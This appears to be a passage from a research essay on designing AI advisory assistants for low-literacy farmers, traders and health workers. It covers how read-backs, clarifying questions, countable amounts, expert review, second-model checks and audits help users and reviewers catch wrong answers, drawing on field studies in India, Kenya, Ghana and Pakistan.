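An assistant can help a farmer check its answer by giving it in a form that she can compare with what she knows, count out or try. A general notice that answers may be wrong gives her nothing to check. In the inequality *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, most of these designs raise *d*, the chance that her check catches an error, or lower *c*, the cost of checking. Others lower *p* by preventing errors, or reduce *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong answer. Researchers have mostly tested whether people find these designs easy to use, and much less often whether people catch more errors with them.

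### Repeating what the assistant understood

Before answering, an assistant can repeat the question and amounts it heard so the merchant can correct a misheard sale price in a few seconds. *SpeakPay* recommends a confirmation step like this before any financial transaction.

People with little schooling notice when an assistant misunderstands them. For *Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems for new users* (2021), Aribandi, Agrawal and Chakraborty built four versions of a Hindi voice bot that answered farming questions. The plainest had a male voice and barely greeted the user. The most elaborate, Rani, had a female voice and a cartoon face, and used the person's preferred name. Three maids, a gardener and a washerwoman tried all four. They liked Rani best, but they rated their trust in any version low when it misunderstood a question. The study didn't test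 whether they would notice a wrong sowing date from a bot that had understood them.

Mobile money offers evidence on a much larger scale. In 2015, customers of M-PESA, Safaricom's payment service, made about 12,000 calls a day to recover money sent to the wrong person (Safaricom, 2015). The company introduced Hakikisha (Swahili for "confirm"), which shows the recipient's name before the customer completes the payment. Android Kenya's *Safaricom says M-PESA Hakikisha slashed erroneous transaction reversals* (2025) reports 4,000 such calls a day ten years later. These are company figures, not trial results, and other changes may have contributed to the drop. But the design makes sense because senders usually know whose name they should see.

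This step makes calls longer, which gives voice services a reason to skip it. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes a phone agent that enrols low-income mothers in India in a health programme. In tests with perfect transcripts, the typical language model captured over 99% of the form's fields correctly. With real recordings, that fell to between 86% and 92%, depending on the speech recogniser. The agent's software rejects a phone number with nine digits, but it can't detect a wrong digit in a ten-digit number. The caller could catch that error if she heard the number read back. Yet the test marks down the model that phrases the next question if it repeats the caller's answer. Dalmia and colleagues do call for ways to confirm or correct the information before large-scale use.

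*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured how well people catch an AI's real mistakes. In the study, 210 adults in the UK read excerpts from recorded conversations in which a person who couldn't see the puzzle board told an AI which pieces to place. The participants chose whether to accept the AI's latest move. The AI had picked the right piece 36% of the time.

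| What participants received | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt expressed on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message plus a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

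The original messages often only repeated the instruction, and people who saw only those messages could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and had almost no effect on acceptance of right ones. So a merchant can notice a mistake more easily if the assistant says "100,000 shillings for 30 days" instead of "the loan you mentioned".

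Participants read the messages and had nothing of their own at stake, so the percentages may not apply to a phone call about a loan. Repeating the question also exposes only misunderstandings, not errors such as applying the wrong formula to the correct amounts.

### Asking for missing facts

An assistant that asks for a missing fact before answering lowers *p*, but models rarely do this unless told to. In the puzzle task, GPT-5.5 asked for clarification after 6.2% of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7%. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that didn't specify what they referred to. When the models answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, and only 5.7% of their answers stated an assumption or mentioned missing information.

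In the FormBharo agent, ordinary software keeps a list of required facts and chooses the next question. The language model only phrases the question, so detecting a missing fact doesn't depend on the model. A loan assistant could work the same way, with a list that includes the amount, the fee, the due date and the expected sale price.

Users also notice when an assistant doesn't ask about their circumstances. *Financial Literacy for Migrant Workers Through Conversational AI*, by Tsai, Woozeer and colleagues, describes a money chatbot developed with migrant workers in Singapore. Early versions asked little about a worker's situation, and the advice felt impersonal. One worker questioned how the chatbot could help without understanding that situation.

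The questions have to use words that people know. *First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service Access* (C R, Voora and colleagues, 2025) compared two apps for finding Indian welfare schemes. The government's myScheme app asks users to fill in a form. Prabodhini, a prototype from the researchers' own laboratory, lets users describe their situation aloud and answers from myScheme's data using GPT-4o and RAG. The participants were 15 low-income cleaners, guards and other workers at a university in South India.

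| Result | myScheme | Prabodhini |
|---|---|---|
| Found a list of schemes | 9 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Average time | 118 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Could use it more confidently | 1 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

The six who couldn't use myScheme needed Telugu, which it doesn't offer. Only two of the other nine managed without help. The myScheme form asked whether they worked in the "organised" or "unorganised" sector and whether they lived in an "urban" or "rural" area. Participants suggested replacing "urban" and "rural" with "city" and "village". With Prabodhini, one man simply said that he came from Ponnala village and wanted to open a stationery shop.

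Making questions easy to ask is a benefit, but the study didn't measure whether the answers were right. Timing stopped when a list of schemes appeared, so a list of schemes the person didn't qualify for would have counted as a success. Five participants finished with Prabodhini in five seconds or less, which is hardly long enough to judge an answer. Only two people went on to the second task, which was to check the eligibility rules.

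Prabodhini shows a transcript next to the spoken answer, which could help users check it. Participants could read the transcript when the synthetic voice was hard to understand. A user who can't read could show it to someone who can.

### Saying when an answer is doubtful

An assistant that expressed doubt only when it was likely to be wrong would show users which answers to check. Expressions of doubt helped in the puzzle experiment when the researchers, who knew which moves were wrong, chose where to place them.

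No real service knows in advance which answers are wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to express doubt, the result was worse than with a precise description alone. Acceptance of wrong moves fell by 7 percentage points, but acceptance of right moves fell by 19. If the same rates applied to an assistant that is right 95% of the time, then for every 1,000 questions its users would reject about 180 more right answers and accept only three or four fewer wrong ones.

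Doubt that models express unprompted is also a weak signal of error. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt, so a listener who trusted every answer without one would accept most of the mistakes. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. An earlier experiment with 404 people, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), found that first-person expressions of doubt made people less confident in an AI system and less likely to agree with its answers to medical questions.

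All of these results come from written text. Speakers can also signal doubt by hesitating or changing their pitch, and a synthetic voice could imitate this. But a pause on a bad phone line may sound like a lost connection, so a plain sentence is probably safer. The sentence should also tell the listener what the doubt is about. If she hears "I'm not sure this spray is allowed on beans", she can ask the dealer about that, whereas "I'm not sure" affects only her estimate of *p*.

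### Amounts that people can count

Whole numbers can cause trouble as well as percentages. MicroSave's *Mobile Wallet Design for Oral Users* (2017) found that many literate Indians could not read a number such as "5025". Someone sending 5,000 rupees to her mother might not know whether to type 500, 5,000 or 50,000.

MicroSave, a consultancy, and its partner My Oral Village designed a payment app that showed the user's balance as countable banknotes. Twenty people in three villages in Uttar Pradesh tried to send money with a prototype. All of them finished, but 14 made at least one mistake. The test didn't include an ordinary app for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the banknotes helped.

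This seems to conflict with SARAL (Hindi for "easy"), a well-known framework of 13 guidelines. *Actionable UI Design Guidelines for Smartphone Applications Inclusive of Low-Literate Users* (Srivastava, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) developed it from the recommendations in 53 papers. One guideline is to use numbers wherever possible, because people who read little are often comfortable with them. Both findings could be right. People learn to recognise digits from phones and calendars, but to read a four-digit amount they also need to know what each position means.

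SARAL's 13 guidelines cover topics such as short menus, everyday words, local icons and help from other people. None is about checking whether information is correct, and some can make checking harder. For example, breaking information into small pieces makes it easier to follow, but a condition may get lost. The review left out voice interfaces. In the evaluation, the researchers asked 20 designers and design researchers, 11 of them students, whether the guidelines were clearly worded and whether existing apps followed them. No low-literate users took part.

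A phone assistant can't show banknotes, but it could ask the merchant to set out bottle caps worth 1,000 shillings each. She would put down eight for what she expects to earn on the stock and eleven for the loan's fee. Seeing that the fee is larger would not require her to subtract or use a percentage, so the caps raise *d* for mistakes in the sum. They don't help her catch a wrong starting figure. If the assistant took 11% to be a yearly rate, it would tell her to put down only one cap for the fee.

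MicroSave recommends giving users an amount in two forms that they can compare, such as banknotes shown on the screen and a spoken figure. Comparing them would reveal a mistake in just one form, but not a wrong calculation used for both, because the two amounts would still match.

### Pictures and product labels

Pictures help people who can't read, but people sometimes misinterpret them. In research that Srivastava and colleagues review, people understood drawings of health symptoms more accurately than photographs. But drawings of actions caused confusion, and users thought a picture of utensils meant a kitchen rather than dishwashing. In another study, people mistook musical notes for birds. Microsoft worked with 570 people in India, the Philippines and South Africa to develop designs that used pictures, voice and video, and the participants strongly preferred these to text. That preference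 doesn't show whether people would understand a drawing of half a capful well enough to measure the right dose.

A photograph taken by the user could provide more direct evidence. A farmer at the dealer's shop could photograph the label on the container, and the assistant could read out the approved crops before recommending anything. If the label listed only soybeans and she grows sesame, she would know not to buy the product. This raises *d* because the list of crops comes from the label rather than the model's memory. The assistant could still misread a worn or blurred label, so it should also ask her to have the dealer read out the crop names.

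### Advice tied to the farmer's own soil

In *Kissan-Dost* ("farmer's friend" in Urdu), Ali, Khan and colleagues (2026) give farmers measurements from their own fields, using soil sensors that track moisture, temperature, acidity and nutrients. A chatbot combines the readings with weather forecasts and farming manuals, then sends advice by WhatsApp as text or a voice note. One message said that moisture in a cotton field had dropped to 30%, that no rain was likely for five days, and that the farmer should therefore water by the next evening.

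A farmer can check part of this by pushing a finger into the soil, so giving her the reading raises *d*. But she can't feel acidity or nitrogen, and a faulty sensor would make wrong advice sound well supported. One sensor unit and its gateway cost $140.

The pilot in Punjab, Pakistan, involved two managers and three field workers on a sugarcane farm and a university vegetable plot. At each site they had a dashboard of graphs for 15 days, then the chatbot for 15 days. Most soon stopped opening the dashboard, and one worker never opened it, but they used the chatbot almost daily. The sugarcane manager postponed watering after the chatbot reported that the soil was moist enough, and the sensor data supported that decision.

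The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Four AI models judged the system's answers to 99 artificial questions and rated as correct about 93% of its answers to the hardest questions. Ali and colleagues say agronomists have not verified these results.

One message from the pilot shows why that matters. The chatbot correctly warned that the soil under the spinach was very acidic, then suggested "lime or neem oil" to reduce the acidity. Lime does this, but neem oil treats pests and plant diseases. The chatbot may have mixed in separate advice about using the oil for spots on the leaves. The worker couldn't afford either treatment, but he called the advice "solid and correct". He had started using the chatbot regularly after its early recommendations proved accurate.

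### Naming the source

When users can't read a citation, the assistant can tell them aloud who endorses its advice. *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (2025) describes design sessions in which low-income adults wanted a clear verdict followed by the reason for it. One participant said that knowing the reason would help them spot the same trick next time.

The source of information may matter more than general training in how to judge it. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) reviews earlier trials in South Asia. An hour of media-literacy training in Bihar had no effect, while WhatsApp corrections from a trusted civil-society organisation increased knowledge and changed behaviour. A months-long course for rural adolescents also worked.

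A trusted name makes people more willing to follow advice, which helps only if the advice is right. If an assistant says "the county agriculture office recommends this" and then gives the wrong dose, the name lowers the farmer's estimate of *p* when it should be higher. A recording of the local officer stating the dose would be safer than a synthetic voice mentioning her office, because the model couldn't change the words. The assistant could still play the wrong recording, so each one should begin by naming the crop and the product. Adding the office's phone number would also lower *c* if someone answers calls.

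### Small trials and pauses

An assistant can suggest trying its advice on a small scale first, which reduces the loss if the advice is wrong. If the merchant borrowed 10,000 shillings on the same terms, she would owe 11,100, sell her stock for 10,800 and lose 300 instead of 3,000. A success would be harder to interpret, because a small batch may sell faster than a large one. MicroSave recommends that payment apps include a practice mode, where people can make mistakes without using real money.

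The assistant can ask the user to wait before a step that can't be undone. An earlier version of M-PESA let customers cancel a payment within 25 seconds of sending it, according to Money in Africa's *M-Pesa users to view recipient’s name before sending cash*. Hakikisha instead has customers check before they pay. MicroSave advises against time limits because they add to the stress poor people already feel about transactions. Fear of an irreversible mistake is an important reason lower-income people ask agents to make payments for them, according to CGAP's *Safaricom Launches Feature to Stop Erroneous Transfers*.

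A pause that gives the user nothing to do raises *c* and leaves *d* unchanged. "Wait before you mix the spray" is therefore less useful than "Before you mix the spray, ask the dealer which crops are on the label".

### One loan answer, before and after

Suppose the merchant asks about her 30-day loan, and the assistant mistakes the 11% fee for a yearly rate. It replies, "Yes, take the loan. At 11%, it is cheaper than a bank loan at 20%, and you will make about 7,100 shillings." She cannot easily tell that this is wrong.

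A redesigned assistant could make the same mistake but give her several chances to find it:

| Design | What the assistant says | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the amounts | "You want to borrow 100,000 shillings for 30 days and sell the stock for 108,000. Is that right?" | A misheard amount |
| Ask for a missing fact | "Will you have sold everything before the 30 days are over?" | A missing late fee |
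| Give the fee in shillings | "The lender will charge you 900 shillings. Did the lender tell you the same?" | A fee taken as a yearly rate |

If she answers that the lender charges 11,000, the assistant can correct itself and ask her to lay out eight caps for what the stock earns and eleven for the fee. She will be three caps, or 3,000 shillings, short. If she doesn't know the fee, the assistant should tell her to ask the lender for the total repayment and the late fee before she accepts.

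The longer conversation might take an extra minute and cost her 4 shillings in airtime and lost time. If 5% of such answers are wrong, each wrong answer would cost her 3,000 shillings, and she would catch four in five of them, then the check is worth 120 shillings on average. Many borrowers couldn't confirm the fee from memory, and only 29% of Malawian borrowers knew their exact fee. If she caught only that share of the errors, the check would still be worth about 44 shillings. Apart from the 29%, the inputs to these estimates are invented. The extra minute would be wasted on a question about when the market opens, so the assistant should save the longer conversation for questions where a mistake is expensive.

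### An experiment with planted mistakes

Nobody knows what the real value of *d* would be in that conversation. The tests of Prabodhini, Kissan-Dost, the Hindi voice bots and the banknote display all involved people from the intended groups, but none included deliberately wrong answers to see who would notice. The puzzle experiment measured how people responded to known mistakes, but its participants were fluent English speakers reading on a screen.

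A better experiment would recruit traders and farmers with limited literacy or numeracy and have them phone an assistant in their own language. Each participant would ask 20 questions about invented loans, purchases and planting decisions, using play money that they could exchange for a small payment at the end. Only two of the 20 answers would be wrong, because frequent mistakes make people unusually suspicious. The mistakes would include an extra zero, a monthly fee given as a yearly one, a missing late fee and a product not approved for the crop.

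The researchers would randomly give some participants plain answers and others one of the redesigned versions. Participants could also spend some of their play money to ask a neighbour or hear a recorded expert, which would show whether a design leads people to check wrong answers or right ones. The researchers would mainly measure what share of wrong answers and what share of right answers participants acted on, and how much they spent on checking. They would explain every mistake before participants left.

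The experiment would need about 170 people in each group to detect a fall from 60% to 45% in the share who act on a particular wrong answer, or about 680 in total to compare plain answers with three redesigns. The researchers should report each kind of mistake separately, because repeating the amounts may help people catch nearly every extra zero but no unapproved sprays. If people miss a mistake under every design, someone other than the user will have to catch it.

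## Moving the check from the user to someone else

In expert review, a qualified person checks the assistant's answers before or after they reach the user. Someone who hears an answer once can easily miss an unapproved spray or an omitted late fee that an agronomist or accountant could spot in a minute. Digital Green's reviewers correct a set of reference answers in advance, but farmers' questions vary, so some services also check the replies they send.

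### An expert approves each answer

In Ghana, an app called Pezego sends its advice through government extension officers. As *Pezego-HITL* describes it, a farmer photographs a pest and submits a report. A language model drafts advice using a pesticide database, and another step checks that each product is registered, that the dose is within limits and that the treatment suits the crop's growth stage. An officer who works in the farmer's area then approves or edits the draft, and the farmer can press a button to call the officer.

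At training workshops, officers reviewed 135 drafts and made substantive changes to 19 (14%). In 16 of the 19, they changed the advice on pesticides, for example by naming a local brand or giving the exact amount to mix in a knapsack sprayer. The 14% isn't the error rate, because a draft without a brand name may be correct. The study also assumes that every draft an officer accepted was correct, so it would not detect a wrong dose that the officer missed.

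Of the 30 officers surveyed, 14 said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, and 25 said it was important to be able to edit its advice. Of the 36 farmers surveyed, 34 said they trusted the advice more because an officer had checked it. These farmers all came from one region, and three-quarters were men. Their answers show only that the check increased trust. Nobody seems to have published results from everyday use, when officers would have to review drafts between field visits.

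Alternatively, the assistant can answer at once and someone else can check the answer afterwards. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp service for cataract patients at a hospital in Bangalore. Within about ten seconds, patients got an answer marked as unverified. A doctor or hospital coordinator then approved or corrected it, and the patient received a second message.

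Experts approved 76% of 1,797 answers and took an average of 160 minutes to respond. A patient whose surgery is next week can wait that long, but a farmer may have finished spraying by then. A caller on a voice line will have hung up, so the service would have to call her back. The experts also never checked a quarter of the answers about topics such as appointments and insurance, partly because many of these questions arrived the day before surgery.

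Approval also means only that one expert agreed. One doctor approved advice that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another changed it to two weeks. The collection of approved answers then contained both, and the chatbot sometimes told patients "10-14 days".

Storing approved answers saves work. Pezego can reuse advice that an officer has approved for the same crop, pest and growth stage, and did so for 59.6% of 1,240 simulated reports. But reuse also repeats any mistake the officer made, and pesticide approvals can change within a year, so each stored answer needs an expiry date.

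### Experts answer what the assistant can't

Experts have less to do if they see only the questions that the assistant can't answer. *ASHABot* describes a chatbot that works this way for community health workers in Rajasthan, India. The bot searches health manuals and guidelines. If it finds no answer, it says so and sends the question to several nurses who supervise health workers. When at least three of them agree, it combines their replies into one answer.

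In a 107-day trial, 20 health workers sent 1,761 messages, and the bot passed 264 questions to 15 nurses. The nurses reached a consensus on only 19. These answers took about 59 hours on average, and by then the health workers had usually found the information elsewhere. The nurses were not paid for this work, and some feared the consequences of putting a wrong answer on record. Many questions also lacked necessary details. One nurse didn't answer a question about how long a pregnant woman could safely walk, because the answer depended on the pregnancy.

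The nurses could listen to the original recordings, which helped when the software transcribed the Hindi word for "weight" as "devotional song". But they were often reluctant to play audio in public, so having the recording doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will listen to it.

A more serious weakness is that the nurses never see wrong answers that the bot gives confidently. Before the trial, two doctors reviewed samples of the bot's answers and gave them average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%. Trainers warned the health workers that the bot could be wrong and told them to consult their nurses when unsure. The workers checked with the nurses at first, but less and less as the bot's answers kept proving correct. They also said they would be more inclined to believe the bot than their nurse if the two disagreed, partly because the bot's welcome messages named the state health department as a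 partner.

The nurse isn't always right either. The bot correctly told one health worker that iron tablets should be taken in the morning on an empty stomach. She thought they should be taken at night after food, and her nurse agreed, so she rejected the bot's answer.

The service has since grown. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* reports 869 registered health workers and more than 24,000 messages, or about 28 per person. But when researchers interviewed 20 health workers in southern Rajasthan for *We Are Tired of Explaining*, 19 had heard of the bot and none had used it in the past month. One cited her workload, and another cited the cost of using WhatsApp. The interviews suggest that registrations overstate regular use, though 20 people can't represent all 869.

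### A local person uses the assistant for the client

These health workers are also intermediaries, because they ask the bot questions on behalf of the women they visit. An extension worker or a shop agent can do the same for a farmer. The intermediary asks about the farmer's circumstances, types or speaks the question, compares the answer with her own training and explains it. She can notice a misheard word, read out a list of approved crops and repeat a dose until the farmer remembers it. Like the farmer support agent in Malawi, she is less useful when she knows no more about the subject than the person she is helping.

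An intermediary can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. One health worker asked ASHABot about an injectable contraceptive that two women feared would make them permanently infertile. She showed them its answer, which was that irregular periods were a temporary side effect and the injection didn't cause infertility, and both came for the injection the next morning. In the later study, two health workers wanted to play an AI voice to family members who resisted their advice. If such an answer were wrong, the client would hear it from both the AI and a person she trusts.

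How the person checking the answers is paid also matters. Indian health workers are paid for each sterilisation client they counsel and follow up, and a shop agent may earn commission on a spray or a loan. The agent then has a reason to keep asking until the assistant recommends something he sells. An operator could instead pay agents the same amount for each conversation, whether or not the client buys anything.

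### Second models and fixed calculators

Software can check every answer within seconds. *Pezego-HITL* tested several versions of the system on the 1,240 simulated reports, before any officer saw the advice:

| Version | Advice that followed the rules |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 62% |
| With passages from documents | 71% |
| With queries to a pesticide database | 83% |
| With a second model criticising the draft | 89% |
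| Full system, including stored answers | 94% |

The database brought the largest improvement. These percentages come from a language model acting as judge. Officers had changed 19 of the 135 workshop drafts. The judge flagged 16 of those and missed 3, and it also flagged 2 drafts that the officers had accepted. The study reports 91.9% agreement between the judge and the officers, but its own counts give 96.3%.

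Second models used to check answers are especially poor at detecting what an answer leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of using a model to check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. When a note contained an added or altered fact, the judges scored it below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. A similar judge might catch a wrong insecticide dose but fail to detect that the answer omits the 14-day wait before harvest.

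Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 37% of the notes with a missing fact and 6% of the complete ones. A farm service could use a fixed list instead. If every spray recommendation must include the product, approved crop, dose, protective clothing and waiting period before harvest, ordinary software can hold back any answer that leaves one of these blank.

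A second model also needs something to check against. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked figures drafted from company accounts. It caught no errors when it couldn't look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts were wrong, although the true figure was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. So an operator shouldn't tell the reviewing model that the first model is nearly always right.

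A fixed calculator is more dependable for loans, provided that it also chooses the formula. If the assistant mistakes the merchant's 11% fee for a yearly rate and passes this to a calculator, her answer will be wrong even though the arithmetic is right. A safer program would collect the loan's terms, including whether the fee covers the whole loan, and calculate the 111,000 shillings itself, though she would still have to know the terms.

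A program that looked up each spray's approved crops in a database could likewise have blocked the recommendation that killed Wu's seedlings. This works only if the database is complete and the speech recogniser transcribed the crop's name correctly.

### How many experts it takes

Suppose a service answers 10,000 questions a day, 5% of the answers are wrong, and an expert can review 150 a day, or about one every three minutes. (These figures are invented, though India's Kisan e-Mitra reports over 8,000 questions a day.) Reviewing every answer would take 67 experts. If software flags the 1,000 most doubtful answers, 7 experts can review those. But if the flagged answers include only 70% of the 500 wrong ones, the other 150 wrong answers still reach users, even if the experts correct every error they see.

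Experts also miss some errors, so the table also includes the more realistic case in which they correct four in five errors. Its figures are based on an assumed cost of 3,000 shillings a day per expert.

| Arrangement | Experts | Wrong answers sent, if experts correct all they see | Wrong answers sent, if they correct 80% | Cost per error prevented, at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 500 | 500 | n/a |
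| Review the flagged tenth | 7 | 150 | 220 | 75 shillings |
| Review everything | 67 | 0 | 100 | About 500 shillings |

Moving from the flagged tenth to full review takes 60 more experts and prevents 120 more errors, at a cost of 1,500 shillings per error prevented. That is worth paying to prevent a ruined crop, but not to correct a market's opening hours, so the subject of a question is also a useful flag. If 500 of the day's questions are about sprays, four experts could review all of them, however confident the answers sound. If the service could reuse stored, approved advice as often as Pezego did in its simulation, full review would need 27 experts instead of 67.

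The provider also needs to know how many wrong answers the flag misses. An eighth expert could review 150 randomly chosen answers a day from the 9,000 unflagged ones, and would find two or three errors a day on average. Over 20 working days, the expert would find about 50, which is enough to estimate that number reasonably well. Users will already have received these answers, so the audit protects them only if the service fixes the cause or phones the people affected in time.

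A simulation of errors in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, supports reviewing cases that AI does not flag as well as those it does. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), when AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised that number to 25.

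### Whether reviewers read what they approve

An expert who approves every draft without reading it will be right 95% of the time if 19 drafts in 20 are correct. Automation bias, or deferring to a machine, seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). No published study seems to have measured this bias among extension workers reviewing farm advice.

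Doctors and nurses don't seem to approve every reply that an AI drafts to patients' messages. In New York, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in other live pilots also seldom used the drafts, and nearly always had to edit them.

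The drafts that clinicians choose can still contain errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used software to look for errors in 1,570 drafts. The software found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in the rest, so clinicians were fairly good at rejecting bad drafts. But a few subtle errors, such as failing to refer a patient for urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. Clinicians may have corrected some of these errors before sending the messages.

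These clinicians could ignore a draft and write their own reply. An extension officer with a queue of 150 drafts and an "approve" button has less freedom to do that. The officers in the Pezego survey already supported an average of about 1,480 farmers each.

An operator can check whether its reviewers are reading the drafts by planting known errors in the queue. If one draft in 50 contains a planted error, an expert who reviews 150 drafts a day will see 60 planted errors in 20 working days. An expert who catches 48 of them is correcting about 80% of errors, as in the table. The software must stop planted drafts from reaching farmers even if the expert approves them. It can also record how long each review takes, to identify drafts approved too quickly to have been checked, such as a spray plan approved in four seconds.

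### What an "expert checked" label does

People seem to trust AI advice more when a label says an expert has checked it. In *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust*, an online experiment, people trusted a skin cancer app's advice more when a dermatologist supervised the AI, and the added trust made them more willing to follow it. But people don't necessarily trust expert-checked AI advice as much as advice from a human alone. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people identical medical advice with different labels. Participants considered the advice less reliable when the label named a doctor and an AI than when it named only a doctor.

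Neither finding shows whether a label makes people follow wrong answers. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) comes closer to testing this, by showing 100 people medical answers with randomly assigned labels. The label "Doctor" made accurate AI answers seem more trustworthy but had no detectable effect on inaccurate ones. This is mildly reassuring, but the study was small, and its participants could read the answers and look for faults, so they had more to judge by besides the label than a farmer who hears a wrong dose.

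Whether a label does harm depends largely on how many errors the reviewers catch. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that users follow half of the wrong answers when there is no review or label. Then 25 people act on a wrong answer. If experts correct 80% of the errors and users follow 90% of the remaining wrong answers because of the label, only 9 people do. If the experts skim and correct only 40%, 27 people do, which is slightly worse than having no review. With these invented numbers, experts have to catch more than about 44% of the errors for review and labeling to do more good than harm. A provider can't know whether its label helps or harms users unless it measures how many errors its reviewers catch.

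The label should therefore state what the expert checked. If it reads "An officer in your district checked this dose for maize yesterday," a farmer growing beans can see that the check doesn't cover her crop.

### What regulators and funders ask

*AI and Responsible Finance*, by CGAP, a partnership that promotes financial services for poor people, groups AI's risks to customers into fraud, data misuse, lack of transparency and poor complaint handling. It notes that chatbots can give wrong or incomplete answers, and cites a US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warning that a chatbot may recognise a dispute but lack the technical ability to investigate and resolve it. CGAP recommends combining chatbots with human help, but doesn't specify how many answers a person should check or what error rate would be acceptable.

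The Hangzhou court was more specific about a provider's duties, but a company could fulfil them with warnings and standard methods such as RAG, without counting its wrong answers. Among funders, GiveDirectly sets a stricter condition, that recipients must do measurably better economically, but a service could meet it on average and still harm the people who get wrong answers.

Funders could fill this gap by contractually requiring each provider to publish the share of wrong answers in a random sample, broken down by language and subject, and to report how many affected users it reached. Regulators can also look for patterns in what customers report. CGAP describes research with the Reserve Bank of India's Innovation Hub in which language models helped identify problems digital borrowers face, such as debt collection practices and misuse of their data. Regulators could analyze complaints about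 AI advice in the same way.

### What people do while they wait

Heavy review can leave people worse off if they turn to a worse source of advice instead. Before using Pezego, 24 of the 36 Ghanaian farmers had bought pest spray from a local shop without any advice. Some had asked neighbours, and 19 had travelled to find an extension officer. Over 85% of the officers said they usually needed at least two hours to give a recommendation, and most of those took up to a day.

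Trained advisers make mistakes too. In the simulated phone calls for *We Are Tired of Explaining*, an actor asked health workers how long a woman needs to rest after sterilisation. Their estimates ranged from eight days to two months, and nobody said the estimate was uncertain or suggested asking a clinician. Another worker flatly denied that a contraceptive injection could affect menstruation, a well-known side effect. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time may well be more accurate than the advice some people get now, but nobody seems to have asked a local-language assistant, extension workers and dealers the same questions and graded the answers without knowing who gave them.

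Review can also take up time that experts would otherwise spend with people, as when an extension officer corrects drafts instead of visiting farms. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that an analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work.

Suppose 1,000 farmers ask about a pest that is eating their maize. If the assistant answers at once and is wrong 5% of the time, 50 of them get bad advice. Expert review reduces the error rate to 1% but takes two days. If 200 farmers buy a spray without waiting for advice and a quarter of them choose the wrong one, 50 make a bad decision. Another 8 of the 800 who wait get bad advice, which brings the total to 58. At these rates, review does more harm than good once more than about a sixth of the farmers give up waiting.

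The service can avoid much of this by holding back only the risky part of an answer. It could immediately tell the farmer what the pest probably is and how to pick off the caterpillars by hand. An officer could then confirm the spray and dose before she buys anything. If no officer replies by evening, the service could give her the number of a staffed advice line, like Anhui's 12316 or GiveDirectly's call centre, so that the shop isn't her only other option.
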